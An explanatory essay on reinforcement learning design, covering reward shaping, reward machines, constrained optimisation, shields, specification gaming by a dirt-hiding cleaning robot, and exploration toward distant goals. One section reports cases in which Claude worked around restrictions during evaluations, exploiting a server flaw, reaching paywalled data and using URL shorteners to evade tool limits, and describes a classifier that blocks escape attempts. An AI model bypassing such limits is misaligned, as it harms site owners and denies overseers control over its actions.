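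In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a remedy, potential-based reward shaping. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which should be higher for more promising states. Whenever the agent moves from s to a new state s′, it receives its ordinary reward plus a bonus of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over an episode that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to sₙ, the discounted bonuses add up to

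[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) that comes from the second. The same happens with Φ(s₂) and every later state except the last. As Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows, this leaves

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

If the potential of the final state is zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. That term is determined by the agent's starting state, so the bonus shifts the return of every policy from a given start by the same amount and doesn't change which policy is best.

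In the example, the designer can set the potential to minus the number of steps left, which is −10 at the start and 0 at the goal. The first step forward then earns 0.99 × (−9) + 10 = 1.09, and stepping back again costs 0.90. In the long run, every policy gains exactly 10:

| Behaviour | Goal reward only | With a bonus of 1 per step nearer | With the potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the goal | 9.1 | 18.7 | 19.1 |
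| Step forward and back for ever | 0 | 50.3 | 10 |
| Stand still | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Walking to the goal is ahead of the loop by 9.1, just as it was with no bonus at all.

The guarantee holds only if the potential depends on the state alone and the bonus uses the same discount factor γ as the task. The dock robot that stayed beside the stacked furniture had a progress bonus that left out γ. If the designer includes γ and also rewards the robot at the dock, the detour is worth more than waiting, for any γ above 0.

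The potential also has to be zero wherever an episode ends. Grześ gives the example of an agent that can finish in either of two states, one with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, the other with no reward and a potential of 1,000. At γ = 0.99, the agent receives about 110 for entering the first state and 990 for entering the second, so it makes the wrong choice. Setting both potentials to zero corrects this. The rule also applies when an episode ends because time has run out, which is easy to overlook.

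If episodes can run forever, γ must be below 1 and the potentials must be bounded, so that γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to zero. Without discounting, the proof assumes that every policy eventually reaches an end state. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that any bonus without this form changes the best policy in some environment.

But an agent still has to find the best policy, and a poor potential can make that harder. Suppose the dock robot's potential is minus its straight-line distance from the dock, with γ = 0.95. When the robot is beside the furniture, 10 metres from the dock, it gets a bonus of 0.5 for every step it waits and a penalty of 0.45 for its first step back towards the side passage. The detour is better in the long run, but these bonuses and penalties discourage it early in training.

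Klassen points out that learning would be easy if the potential of each state equaled the best return the agent can get from there. But a designer who knew all those values would already have solved the task, so real potentials are estimates. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* (2023), a study of a running humanoid robot, most successes of reinforcement learning in robotics have instead relied on simpler bonuses that lack the guarantee.

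### Subgoals, options, sketches and reward machines

Sometimes a designer can't say how far away the goal is, but knows which stages the task has to go through. There are several ways to specify these stages:

| Form of structure | What the designer supplies | What is left for the agent to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Subgoals | States worth reaching on the way | How to get from one to the next |
| Options | Where each skill can start and when it stops, and sometimes the skill itself | When to use each skill, and any skills the designer left out |
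| Policy sketches | An ordered list of named steps for each task | What each name means and when each step is finished |
| Reward machines | The events that matter, a way to detect them, and a diagram of stages and rewards | How to bring the events about, and in which order if the diagram allows several |

Sutton wants agents to discover their own options, but a designer can supply them too. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) specifies where each option can start, how it behaves and when it stops. A designer who already knows that doorways matter needs only a few minutes to define an option for leaving a room.

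A policy sketch requires less of the designer. Andreas, Klein and Levine (2016), in *Modular Multitask Reinforcement Learning with Policy Sketches*, tested the idea in a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft, where an agent gathers materials and makes things from them. The sketch for a bridge could be "get iron, get wood, use factory". Nobody tells the agent what these names mean. Each name has its own small neural network, which selects actions until it outputs a stop signal, and then the next name's network takes over. The agent uses the same "get wood" network in every task whose sketch contains that name, so the network learns what those tasks have in common.

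This agent completed 89% of the tasks it had trained on. An agent with a separate policy for each task completed 44%, and one that discovered its own options completed 47%. A single network that received the whole sketch as an extra input completed 49%. That network had the same information, so the benefit came mainly from using the sketch to divide the agent into reusable parts. The researchers then wrote sketches for two new tasks of four steps each. Without further training, the divided agent completed 77% of its attempts and the single network completed 1%.

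A reward machine specifies more, as in Toro Icarte and colleagues' example of an agent that has to bring coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations. The agent begins in a "no coffee" stage and moves to a "has coffee" stage when it picks up coffee. Reaching the office then earns a reward of 1, while stepping on a decoration at any time ends the episode with no reward. The designer has to define these stages and the transitions between them, and provide detectors for coffee, the office and decorations.

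Because the agent can read the diagram, it can learn more from each experience. If it wanders into the office without coffee, it can work out that the same move would have earned a reward of 1 with coffee, and learn from that too. On ten tasks in the Minecraft-like game, agents that reused experience in this way learned far better than an agent that had the same rewards but used a standard algorithm. Toro Icarte and colleagues call the standard algorithm hopeless on these tasks. They also computed potential-based bonuses from the diagrams. The bonuses helped two of the three kinds of agent in the grid games, but didn't help in a game where the agent and the objects moved continuously.

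### Planning over an expert's model

Jewett and Saisubramanian (2025), in *Learning with Expert Abstractions for Efficient Multi-Task Continuous Control*, combined subgoals and potential-based shaping with a planner. An expert supplies a simplified model of the task and a rule for converting the agent's exact situation into a state of that model. In one of their simulated tasks, the agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in the next room. The simplified model can be a grid, with actions such as moving to the next cell, picking up the key and opening the door. Training then works as follows:

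1. A planner finds the shortest path to the goal in the simplified model.
2. The next state on that path becomes the agent's subgoal.
3. The policy takes in the subgoal and the agent's exact situation, and chooses a movement.
4. The agent receives a potential-based bonus, where the potential is minus the cost of the path that remains.
5. A standard learning algorithm updates the policy.

If the agent strays from the path, the planner finds a new one. The expert doesn't need to know what forces move the agent from one cell to the next, because the agent learns that from practice.

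Jewett and Saisubramanian compared this agent with four others on tasks that took hundreds of steps, averaging the results over five training runs. With the grid model, their agent consistently had the highest success rate and needed the least practice. On the harder tasks, it needed both its subgoals and its bonuses. An agent with the same bonuses but no subgoals did as well in a simple U-shaped maze and nearly as well at fetching the key, but had trouble when the layout changed from one episode to the next. An agent with the same subgoals but no such bonuses eventually learned to fetch the key, but failed to cross a room with even one wall of lava.

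The planner also helped in situations the agent had not met in training. After training in mazes with at most one wall across them, the agent succeeded more than 90% of the time in mazes with two or three. After learning to deliver red and blue objects, it delivered green and yellow ones 60% of the time, since the planner could still guide it. All four rival methods also used some expert knowledge, so these results compare ways of using it and don't measure how much better the agent did than one with only a goal.

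The effect of a faulty model depends on the fault. A locked door takes up only part of a grid cell, so a carelessly designed model doesn't record which side of the door the agent is on, and the planner may then set a subgoal that the agent can't reach. Jewett and Saisubramanian noticed this and corrected the model before their experiments, so they did not measure the damage. They left in some smaller errors, and the agent succeeded despite them. For example, the agent could slip through a partly open door that the model still counted as closed.

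They also tested a coarser model that recorded only which room the agent was in and which objects it was near. This worked well for the task with the key, where the important features are the rooms and the door. But the U-shaped maze and the lava crossing each consist of a single room, so the model gave almost no guidance and the agent did poorly. The model was accurate for those tasks, but it left out the walls and the lava that the agent had to get around.

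### Whether built-in structure limits the agent

Critics of built-in structure argue that it eventually holds an agent back, and some of the clearest evidence comes from researchers who favour it. Dubey and colleagues made a very simple game with a robot, a princess and some rewards hidden in empty space. Thirty people assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

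Toro Icarte and colleagues found a similar limit in a simulated running robot that had to go back and forth between two points as often as possible. One agent learned a separate option for reaching each point and completed about six laps in 1,000 steps. It ran at full speed until it reached each point, so it overshot before it could turn round. An agent that used the reward machine without dividing the task into options learned to slow down before turning, and completed nine. But on a second task, where the robot only had to run forward past a series of markers, the agent with options did best. Optimising each stage separately works well if it doesn't matter how the agent arrives at the next one.

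A single plan can also be too restrictive. In the Minecraft-like game, the agent can build either an iron bridge or a rope bridge, and which is quicker depends on where it starts. If the reward machine contains only the plan for the iron bridge, the agent gets no credit for building the rope bridge. *Maximally Permissive Reward Machines* (Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, 2024) instead builds machines that accept every plan a planner can find. It proves that the best policy under such a machine is at least as good as the best policy under a machine built from any one of those plans. The policy is also optimal for the task if the planner's description includes every waypoint an optimal policy needs. If the description leaves out grass, for example, no machine built from it will allow the rope bridge.

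The experiments covered three tasks, with ten maps for each and 10 million training steps per agent. The agents with all the plans earned higher rewards in the end but took longer to reach them, because they had more possibilities to try. In one example, where the agent had to obtain either gold or a gem, the agent with all the plans finished in 60 steps by going for the gem. An agent restricted to getting gold over a rope bridge took 63 steps, and one restricted to the iron bridge had still not learned to finish. A designer can loosen the structure to get a better final policy, but the agent will need more training.

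Another reply to the critics is that an agent can override some kinds of structure. Wiewiora (2011) proved that, for several learning algorithms, potential-based bonuses have the same effect on learning as adding the potentials to the agent's initial value estimates, which experience gradually corrects. This also brings the two positions closer together, since Sutton and Barto themselves recommend putting human knowledge into the initial value function.

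Jewett and Saisubramanian make the same reply about their own method. They prove that the expert's model doesn't change the best policy, and conclude that with unlimited training even a very inaccurate model would do no lasting harm. The proof assumes a learning algorithm that eventually reaches the best policy, which neural networks don't guarantee. It also covers the coarse room model, but the agent did poorly with that model in the training it actually had. The quality of the structure therefore still matters a great deal when training is limited.

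Designers can also withdraw structure as training goes on. According to Grześ, the potentials may change during training under fairly mild conditions, so a designer could gradually shrink them to zero. A designer could also remove the bonus that made the bicycle go in circles, but by then the agent might have practised only circling and never seen the goal.

Structure is harder to withdraw when the agent can't act without it. If the dock robot's only actions are options for going from one doorway to the next, training can't teach it to cut across an open-plan office. The designer can remove this limit by also giving the robot ordinary movements, but then it has more to explore.

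## The case for adding limits on conduct to the goal

A designer who lets a robot move only from doorway to doorway rules out many harmful routes, but also every useful route that doesn't follow the doorways. The third position avoids losing those useful routes by ruling out only specific harms, such as hitting a person, and otherwise leaving the method open.

Supporters want limits because a reward covers only what the designer put into it. The dock robot gets a reward of 1 at the dock whether it drove around a vase or through it. At γ = 0.99, arriving one step sooner raises its return by about 1%, and breaking the vase doesn't lower it, so the best policy is to hit the vase if it stands on the shortest path.

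### Side effects

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, use "negative side effect" to mean damage an agent does to its surroundings while pursuing its goal. In their example, a robot has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. The designer could penalise the robot for breaking the vase, but the room also has walls, furniture and electrical sockets, and nobody can list everything a robot might damage. They argue that the designer's real aim is usually closer to "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment". They also expect side effects to be harmful on average, because people have often arranged their surroundings to suit themselves.

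A general penalty for changing the environment would save the designer from writing the list. But it is hard to define change in a way that gives sensible results:

| What the penalty measures | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Difference from the starting state | If a person moves a chair, the robot has a reason to stop them or put it back |
| Difference from what would have happened if the robot had done nothing | Doing nothing can itself do damage, for example if the robot is holding a heavy box |
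| The robot's power to cause changes | The robot may break a vase now to remove its option of breaking it later |

The result also depends on how the designer describes the world. A spinning fan counts as constant change if the description includes the position of its blades, and as no change if it only records that the fan is on.

Later work concentrated on effects that are hard to undo. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) includes a test based on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player can push boxes but not pull them, so a box pushed into a corner stays there. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) cites two newer measures. Relative reachability penalises an agent for making situations harder to reach than they would have been if it had done nothing, and attainable utility preservation penalises it for changing how well it could achieve other goals. *SafeLife 1.0* concluded that both needed more research before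 they could work in large, changing environments. Without a reliable general measure, a designer has to list specific harms, such as collisions, and will miss some.

### Maximising reward under a limit

Once the designer has named a harm, the agent can keep a separate count of it. In a constrained Markov decision process, each step brings a cost as well as a reward, and the agent has to solve this problem:

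maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

Here π is the policy, R(π) is its expected return, C(π) is its expected total cost and d is the limit. If each collision has a cost of 1 and d = 0.01, the robot may average at most one collision per 100 trips. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, credits this model to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman.

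The usual way to solve it is to turn the limit into a penalty. The Lagrangian combines both parts in one formula:

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ(C(π) − d)

The penalty weight λ is the price the agent pays for each unit of cost, and it can't be negative. For any fixed λ, the agent has an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The designer doesn't have to choose λ, because training can adjust it after each round:

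λ ← max(0, λ + η(C(π) − d))

The step size η sets how fast λ changes. λ rises when the agent exceeds the limit, which increases the penalty for harm, and falls when the agent stays below it.

Suppose the dock robot can take two routes. Route A takes 10 minutes and has a 4% chance of a collision, and route B takes 14 minutes and has a 0.5% chance. With a fixed penalty of λ minutes per collision, the expected time plus penalty is 10 + 0.04λ minutes for route A and 14 + 0.005λ minutes for route B. Route B is better only if 0.035λ is more than 4, which means λ must be above about 114.

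Now suppose the designer sets no price and instead limits expected collisions to 1% per trip. If the robot may choose at random, taking route A with probability p, the limit requires

0.04p + 0.005(1 − p) ≤ 0.01

This allows any p up to 1/7. The best policy therefore takes route A on one trip in seven, and its average trip lasts 13.4 minutes. In 700 trips, the robot would have about four collisions on its 100 trips by route A and three on its 600 trips by route B.

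This may not be what the designer wanted, because anyone on route A still faces a 4% risk whenever the robot comes past. The safer trips by route B only bring down the average. To keep the risk of every trip below 1%, the designer has to apply the limit to each trip separately, which allows only route B.

The same example shows how training finds the penalty. Suppose λ starts at 0, η is 1,000, and in each round the robot takes whichever route is better at the current λ. It takes route A for four rounds, and λ rises by 30 each round until it reaches 120. The robot then switches to route B, which is safer than the limit requires, so λ slowly falls until route A is better again. From then on, the robot repeats a cycle of seven rounds, taking route A once and route B six times. Averaged over the cycle, this is exactly the best policy. But if the designer stops training and keeps only the latest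 policy, the robot will always take route A or always take route B, depending on when training stopped.

### Whether a penalty in the reward would do

Critics reply that a separate limit is unnecessary because a designer can write any limit into the reward. For example, Sutton and Barto's can-collecting robot loses reward when it bumps into things. In the two-route example, a penalty of 150 minutes per collision makes the robot take route B without a separate limit or an adjustable λ.

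This works if the designer knows the right penalty, but designers rarely do. Suppose building work lengthens route B to 20 minutes. The robot now takes route A unless the penalty is above about 286 minutes, so the penalty of 150 no longer keeps it on route B. Its collision rate rises from 0.5% to 4%, although nobody has changed the reward. With a 1% limit, retraining would raise λ until the robot again took route A no more than one time in seven.

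A designer is also more likely to know what rate of collisions is acceptable than how many minutes a collision is worth. Safety rules and insurance contracts can specify a rate, and people can check whether the robot has kept to it.

Sometimes a fixed penalty is the better choice, though. If the only harm is a scratch that costs a known amount to repair, a fixed penalty lets the robot weigh the repair cost against the time saved. A 1% limit ignores time, and would still send the robot by route B on six trips out of seven even if route B took three hours. A limit can also be impossible to meet. Neither route meets a limit of 0.4%, so λ would keep rising forever unless the robot had a safer option, such as staying where it is.

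### Harm during learning

With either a penalty or a limit on average cost, the agent learns about collisions by having them. A robot that makes 20 practice trips by route A has a 44% chance of having no collisions, and may then conclude that the route is safe. More practice gives a better estimate but causes more harm. If each round of training in the two-route example took 500 trips, the robot would have about 80 collisions before λ was high enough to make it switch routes.

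Amodei and colleagues call the problem of avoiding harm while an agent explores "safe exploration". A cleaning robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but it should not put a wet mop in an electrical socket. Common exploration methods choose actions at random or assume that unfamiliar actions are good, so they do nothing to avoid danger. A little prior knowledge helps a lot. In their example, someone who wants to learn about tigers needs to know very little about them to see that buying a book is safer than buying a tiger.

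They suggest several ways to use such knowledge. The agent can practise in a simulator, or start from demonstrations and stay close to them. It can also explore freely wherever it could recover from its worst mistake, as a drone might when flying high above the ground. Osei mentions a 2017 method by Joshua Achiam and colleagues that comes with guarantees about meeting the limit at every policy update. But the limit is usually on average cost, so individual collisions can still happen.

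### Shields

A shield checks each action before the agent carries it out and replaces any action it classifies as unsafe. It can work both during and after training. Amodei and colleagues describe a simple version for a robot helicopter. Whenever the helicopter gets too close to the ground, a fixed routine takes over from the policy and spins the propellers to gain height.

A shield has to act before harm becomes unavoidable. If the dock robot drives at 1 metre per second and braking slows it by 0.5 metres per second each second, it needs 1 metre to stop. A shield that starts braking half a metre from a person is too late.

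The designer therefore needs to know quite a lot:

- which situations the agent must never enter
- how each action will change the agent's situation, at least well enough to predict danger
- how to detect the relevant objects, such as people and walls
- what the agent can safely do instead

Designers can meet these requirements when only a few things can go wrong and they know all of them in advance. Amodei and colleagues doubt that anyone could do this for an agent that runs a power grid or carries out search and rescue.

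A shield can use a trained network to detect danger. In *SIGN*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a drone to search an unfamiliar building for the place shown in a photograph. A separate network uses the drone's depth camera and proposed action to predict the probability of a collision. If the probability is above 50%, the safety module slows the drone and turns it towards a clearer direction, repeating this up to five times. If that doesn't help, the drone stops moving forward and turns on the spot.

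People still had to supply much of the knowledge. The network learned from simulated collisions, but training on these alone gave poor predictions because the estimated risk didn't rise smoothly as the drone approached an obstacle. Yan and colleagues added labels from a formula that raises the risk steeply once an obstacle is within 0.9 metres, a margin they chose to suit the drone's top speed.

The safety module was tested in 90 simulated flights among poles, with a simple controller that steered straight for the goal in place of the learned search policy. The drone reached the goal without a collision in 87 flights. The three failures were mostly due to inaccurate predictions that made the drone react too late. A learned shield can't offer the guarantee that a shield based on an accurate model could, because its predictions can be wrong.

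Yan and colleagues also trained the search policy without enforcing safety, because enforcement would "greatly hinder exploration" in narrow indoor spaces. This is reasonable in a simulator, but on a real drone it would mean giving up protection during learning, which is one of the main reasons to use a shield.

### A cleaning robot that hid the dirt

Osei tested whether a penalty on specific behaviour could correct a faulty reward. A simulated robot moves around a 5×5 grid with four patches of dirt and a bin. It can carry one patch at a time to the bin, or cover a patch with a rug. The reward comes from a sensor that counts the cells that don't look dirty. Picking up dirt and covering it both raise the count by 1, so the robot can score well by covering the dirt instead of cleaning it, an example of specification gaming.

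Osei first checked this with two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts. The policy that covered dirt had an average sensor score of 24.0 and put nothing in the bin. The policy that cleaned properly scored 23.9 and delivered 3.6 patches.

The main experiment compared two learning agents on a single layout. One learned only from the sensor, with a potential-based bonus for approaching dirt or the bin. The other also received a penalty of 2 for each patch it covered and for any load it was still carrying at the end. For this second agent, covering a patch therefore added 1 to the reward and subtracted 2. Osei fixed λ at 2 instead of letting training adjust it.

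| Result after training | Sensor reward only | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Final sensor score | 23 | 23 |
| Patches covered | 2 | 0 |
| Patches delivered to the bin | 0 | 2 |

Besides the penalty, the second agent had 800 training episodes instead of 500, and half of each training batch came from 20 demonstrations of proper cleaning. In an earlier version, newer experience had overwritten the demonstrations, and the agent went back towards delivering nothing. The penalty removed the incentive to cover dirt, but the agent apparently needed the demonstrations to learn what to do instead. The experiment is therefore better evidence for combining limits with other human-supplied structure than for using limits alone.

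Osei also proved that, on this grid, the total gain in sensor score equals the number of patches delivered plus the number of penalised events. If a designer capped penalised events at K, the number of patches delivered would have to be at least the sensor gain minus K. Osei didn't train an agent with such a cap, and the robot could satisfy it by doing nothing, since a gain of 0 requires no deliveries.

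The relationship also reveals a flaw in the trained agent. Its sensor gain was 3 and it delivered two patches, so it must have been penalised once. It covered no dirt, so it must have ended the episode still carrying a load, although Osei writes that the final policy never abandoned any. Discounting may be part of the reason. At γ = 0.95, picking up a load 20 steps before the end earns 1 immediately, while the later penalty is discounted to about 0.7. The robot can therefore gain reward by picking up dirt that it never delivers.

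The proof works because Osei knew every way to cheat in a world of 25 cells. If the robot could also push dirt under a sofa, the sensor score would rise with no penalty and the guarantee would fail.

### Correcting a learned path

Zhang, Jiang and Chen (2026), in *SaferPath*, applied limits to navigation models that other researchers had already designed. These models learn from recordings of robot journeys instead of by reinforcement learning, so the experiment tests limits on a finished policy and not limits during training. The system works in five steps:

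1. The navigation model takes in camera images and proposes a path.
2. Another network estimates depth from the camera image, and SaferPath converts this into a map of where the robot can drive.
3. An optimiser stretches or squeezes the path to keep it away from obstacles, allowing for the robot's width, while changing it as little as possible.
4. A controller works out the speeds and turns needed to follow the new path.
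5. If no version of the path is safe, the robot stops and turns towards open space until it finds one.

Zhang and colleagues ran 50 simulated trials in each setting, with three navigation models: GNM, ViNT and NoMaD. A trial counted as a success if the robot reached its goal or got out of the obstacle field within the time limit.

| Setting | Model | Success, alone → with SaferPath | Collisions per trial, alone → with SaferPath |
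|---|---|---|---|
| Corridors with unexpected obstacles in the middle | GNM | 26% → 74% | 1.22 → 0.06 |
| | ViNT | 80% → 94% | 0.80 → 0.08 |
| | NoMaD | 20% → 94% | 2.34 → 0.06 |
| Dense obstacles | NoMaD | 38% → 96% | 2.66 → 0.04 |
| Narrow corridors | GNM | 0% → 76% | 4.36 → 0.42 |
| | ViNT | 0% → 80% | 4.04 → 0.16 |
| | NoMaD | 0% → 54% | 4.10 → 0.52 |

In the two-route example, the safer choice takes the robot four minutes longer. Here, by contrast, the limits greatly improved both success and safety, probably because hitting things had kept the robots from reaching their goals. Limits reduce performance only if the best way to reach the goal would break them.

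Specifying the limits was not enough, because a robot also has to find a path within them quickly enough to use it. When Zhang and colleagues replaced their optimiser with a standard one, ViNT's success rate in the narrow corridors fell from 80% to 0%. Removing only the map lowered it to 60%, and removing only the emergency stop lowered it to 70%. The map covers only what the camera can see, so the robot may still hit obstacles outside its view.

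### Making one room unattractive

Single-goal learning allows another kind of limit, because the agent heads for states whose learned representations (lists of numbers) resemble the goal's. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* describes an experiment in a simulated four-room maze in which researchers set the representation of every state in one room to the exact opposite of the goal's. The whole room then scored −1 on the agent's scale, where 1 means identical to the goal.

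The agent avoided the room during both training and testing and found other ways to the goal. This also worked when the researchers chose a different room. They call the experiments preliminary and plot the agent's behaviour without reporting how often it avoided the room.

The method discourages harm during learning without a penalty that somebody has to tune. But the designer must already know which states are dangerous, which is easy for a room with a wet floor and much harder for every place where a child might run out. The method also doesn't physically stop the agent from entering the room, so the agent would still need a shield if one visit could be disastrous.

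### Restrictions that language models worked around

Language-model agents often have limits in the form of instructions, access controls and restricted tools. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of case in which its model, Claude, did something it should not have done:

- It exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
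- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website.
- It worked around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token.
- It used URL-shortening services to get around limits in the tool it used to fetch web pages.

In most of the cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Some of the cases involved US government websites. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it reported earlier in the year, but it still cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*).

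Training on goals is one possible cause. If an agent earns reward only for finishing its task, it gains nothing by stopping at a paywall. But the incidents alone can't show that this is why Claude acted as it did. Claude may also have misunderstood what it was allowed to do. Finding the cause would require comparing models with different training.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes what amounts to a shield. A classifier checks for attempts to probe or escape a testing environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This doesn't depend on the model stopping itself, but it covers only the behaviour its designers thought to include. A classifier for escape attempts might not catch a model that submits a false form on a website it has permission to use.

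## Whether an agent can find a distant goal without guidance

An agent that gets a reward only at the goal and starts by acting at random may reach it within minutes or never, depending on the task.

### How long random search takes

Suppose the dock robot starts against a wall at one end of a corridor, and the dock is 20 cells away. At each step it rolls one cell forward or back with equal probability, and a step into the wall leaves it in place. It needs 2 steps on average to leave the first cell. Getting past a later cell takes longer, because the robot may slip back first and have to recover the lost ground. Each further cell adds 2 steps, so the whole trip takes

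2 + 4 + 6 + … + 40 = 420 steps

Now suppose the robot instead has to choose correctly between two doors 20 times in a row, and every wrong door leads back to the start. Let Eₙ be the average number of choices it takes to get n right in a row. The robot needs Eₙ₋₁ choices to get n − 1 right and one more to attempt the last, and half the time it then has to start again:

Eₙ = Eₙ₋₁ + 1 + ½Eₙ, so Eₙ = 2Eₙ₋₁ + 2

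Since E₁ = 2, the answer for 20 choices is 2²¹ − 2, or about 2.1 million.

At one action per second, the corridor takes 7 minutes and the doors take 24 days. Doubling the length of both tasks raises these times to 27 minutes and about 70,000 years.

Both tasks have a single reward at the end, and a perfect agent solves either one in 20 actions. But a mistake in the corridor sets the agent back only one cell, while a mistake at the doors erases all its progress. Many manipulation tasks are more like the doors. For example, a robot arm that drops a peg just short of its hole has to find, grasp and lift it again.

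### Why counting rewards doesn't measure difficulty

A denser reward doesn't always make such tasks easier, though researchers often blame their difficulty on how rare the rewards are. In *Zero-Incentive Dynamics*, Molinghen and Lenaerts (2025) tested this on a small map with 101 possible moves, 3 of which led to the exit and earned a reward. Disabling up to four of the unrewarded moves raised the share of moves with a reward from 3 in 101 to as much as 3 in 97. But an agent moving at random found the exit less often, presumably because the disabled moves had helped it get there. This is a single counterexample, and the change in density was tiny.

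Molinghen and Lenaerts argue that agents have trouble reaching a distant goal when some of the necessary steps earn no reward. In their main example, four agents have to cross a room with coloured lasers. An agent can safely block a laser of its own colour so that the others can pass, but it dies if it walks into a laser of another colour. The agents earn rewards for collecting gems and reaching the exit, but not for getting past a laser. Two learning methods designed to discover subgoals did no better in this task than a method without subgoals. Molinghen and Lenaerts suspect that both methods can only discover subgoals that already lead to some reward.

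In a smaller version of the game, agents learned a good policy much faster with a potential-based bonus for the first time each agent crossed each laser. In tests that delayed this bonus by up to four steps, agents did better with shorter delays, although the number of rewards was the same. A dock robot that has to call a lift faces the same problem, since pressing the button earns nothing and the reward comes much later.

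### Learning from attempts that fail

A designer can add a bonus only after working out which steps are necessary. Another approach is to have the agent learn more from its failures. In 2017 Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues published hindsight experience replay, which changes the goal after the attempt. If the robot sets out for the dock and ends up in a broom cupboard, training treats the trip as a successful attempt to reach the cupboard. This requires a goal-conditioned policy, but it gives the robot at least one success to learn from on every trip.

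Relabelling teaches the robot to reach places where it has already been, but gives it no particular reason to go anywhere new. When Liu and colleagues gave such an agent a single difficult goal, the agent rarely reached it. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) found that relabelling with more distant goals also made policies trained by imitation worse at reaching nearby ones. Policies trained by reinforcement learning were affected less. Performance could also stay strong if training included distant goals but chose near ones more often.

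### Contrastive reinforcement learning

Contrastive reinforcement learning, which Benjamin Eysenbach and colleagues introduced in 2022, also learns from whatever the agent happened to reach. Instead of counting successes, it learns to predict which states tend to follow which actions:

1. The agent tries to reach a goal, and the computer stores everything it saw and did.
2. Training picks a stored moment, consisting of a state s and an action a, and looks some random number of steps ahead in the same attempt. The state it finds there is the positive example. At γ = 0.99, it is about 100 steps ahead on average.
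3. Training shuffles the later states that belong to other stored moments and uses them as negative examples.
4. One network turns the state and action into a list of numbers, φ(s, a). Another turns each later state into a list of the same length, ψ. Multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives a score.
5. Training adjusts both networks so that the positive example scores higher than the negatives.
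6. The policy learns to choose the action whose φ(s, a) has the highest score with ψ(g), the representation of the goal.

Step 5 amounts to a multiple-choice test, in which the networks have to pick out the state that really came later. The probability they assign to the right answer is

exp(score of the positive) / sum of exp(score) over all the examples

With one positive that scores 2 and three negatives that score 0, the probability is 7.39/10.39, or 71%. Training raises the average logarithm of this probability over many stored moments.

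A well-trained score is the logarithm of how much more likely the agent is to be in that later state after this action than it is in general. If turning left makes the robot four times as likely as usual to end up at the lift, the score for the lift is log 4, or about 1.4. How often the robot visits the lift in general doesn't depend on its next action, so the action with the highest score also maximises its discounted time there.

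This holds for states that the agent has visited. Until the agent first reaches the goal, it has no data on which actions lead there, so the score for the goal is a guess. Liu and colleagues therefore expected the method to work badly with a single distant goal.

### One distant goal and no rewards

In earlier versions of contrastive learning, agents practised on goals that people had chosen, ranging from easy to difficult. Liu and colleagues changed only the goals, giving the agent the same difficult one in every attempt. They used no rewards, demonstrations or subgoals. Three of their tasks used a simulated robot arm and the fourth used a maze.

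| Task | Successes with random actions | Attempts before the first success with a single goal |
|---|---|---|
| Put a lid on a box | 0 in 75 million steps | 3,197 |
| Move a block to another bin | 0 in 75 million steps | 9,329 |
| Put a peg in a hole | 0 in 75 million steps | 15,895 |
| Find the way through a spiral maze | 0 in 40 million steps | 11,724 |

The numbers of attempts are averages over five training runs. Each attempt with the robot arm lasted 125 steps, so the agent first solved even the peg task after only about 2 million steps.

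The agent developed skills long before it succeeded. It first learned to move its hand, then to nudge and slide the object, and finally to pick it up. Some of its behaviour had no obvious use, such as punching the lid to flip it over. Different training runs also produced different solutions. In the task with two bins, one agent pushed the block against the wall and flicked it across, while another picked it up and gently dropped it.

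On all four tasks, the agent with one difficult goal did considerably better than an agent that practised on easy, medium and difficult goals that people had chosen. Agents trained with other algorithms rarely reached the goal, though one method that generates its own subgoals had some success in the maze. One of these agents received a dense reward for progress. It learned to collect more of this reward during training but seldom reached the goal.

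That is strong evidence that a distant goal doesn't always require guidance. But Liu and colleagues changed both the algorithm and the reward between the agents they compared, so the result doesn't show that dense rewards are harmful in general. Contrastive learning might do even better with a good dense reward.

The phrase "single goal" also describes only how the agent gathered experience. The policy updates used many different stored states as goals, and the agent performed worse when they used only the one difficult goal. The agent apparently needs to learn to reach many states in order to reach the difficult one.

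### Why the agent explores before it succeeds

*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* explains how the agent can make progress while its score for the goal is still a guess. The explanation starts from what contrastive training does to φ(s, a), which is to bring it close to the average representation of the states that follow. Scoring an action against the goal is then the same as averaging the resemblance between those later states and the goal:

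φ(s, a) · ψ(g) = average of ψ(later state) · ψ(g)

The policy therefore behaves as if it were rewarded for being in states that resemble the goal. This resemblance depends on the agent's representations, which change as it learns.

At first, all the representations are nearly alike, so every state resembles the goal. Training then has to tell the visited states apart, which means reducing what they have in common. In this analysis every representation has length 1, so if two states both have a resemblance of 0.9 to the goal, the score between them can't be lower than 0.62, even if neither ever follows the other. Training can separate them further only by making them less like the goal. States on failed paths therefore lose their resemblance, while unvisited states keep more of theirs and attract the agent next.

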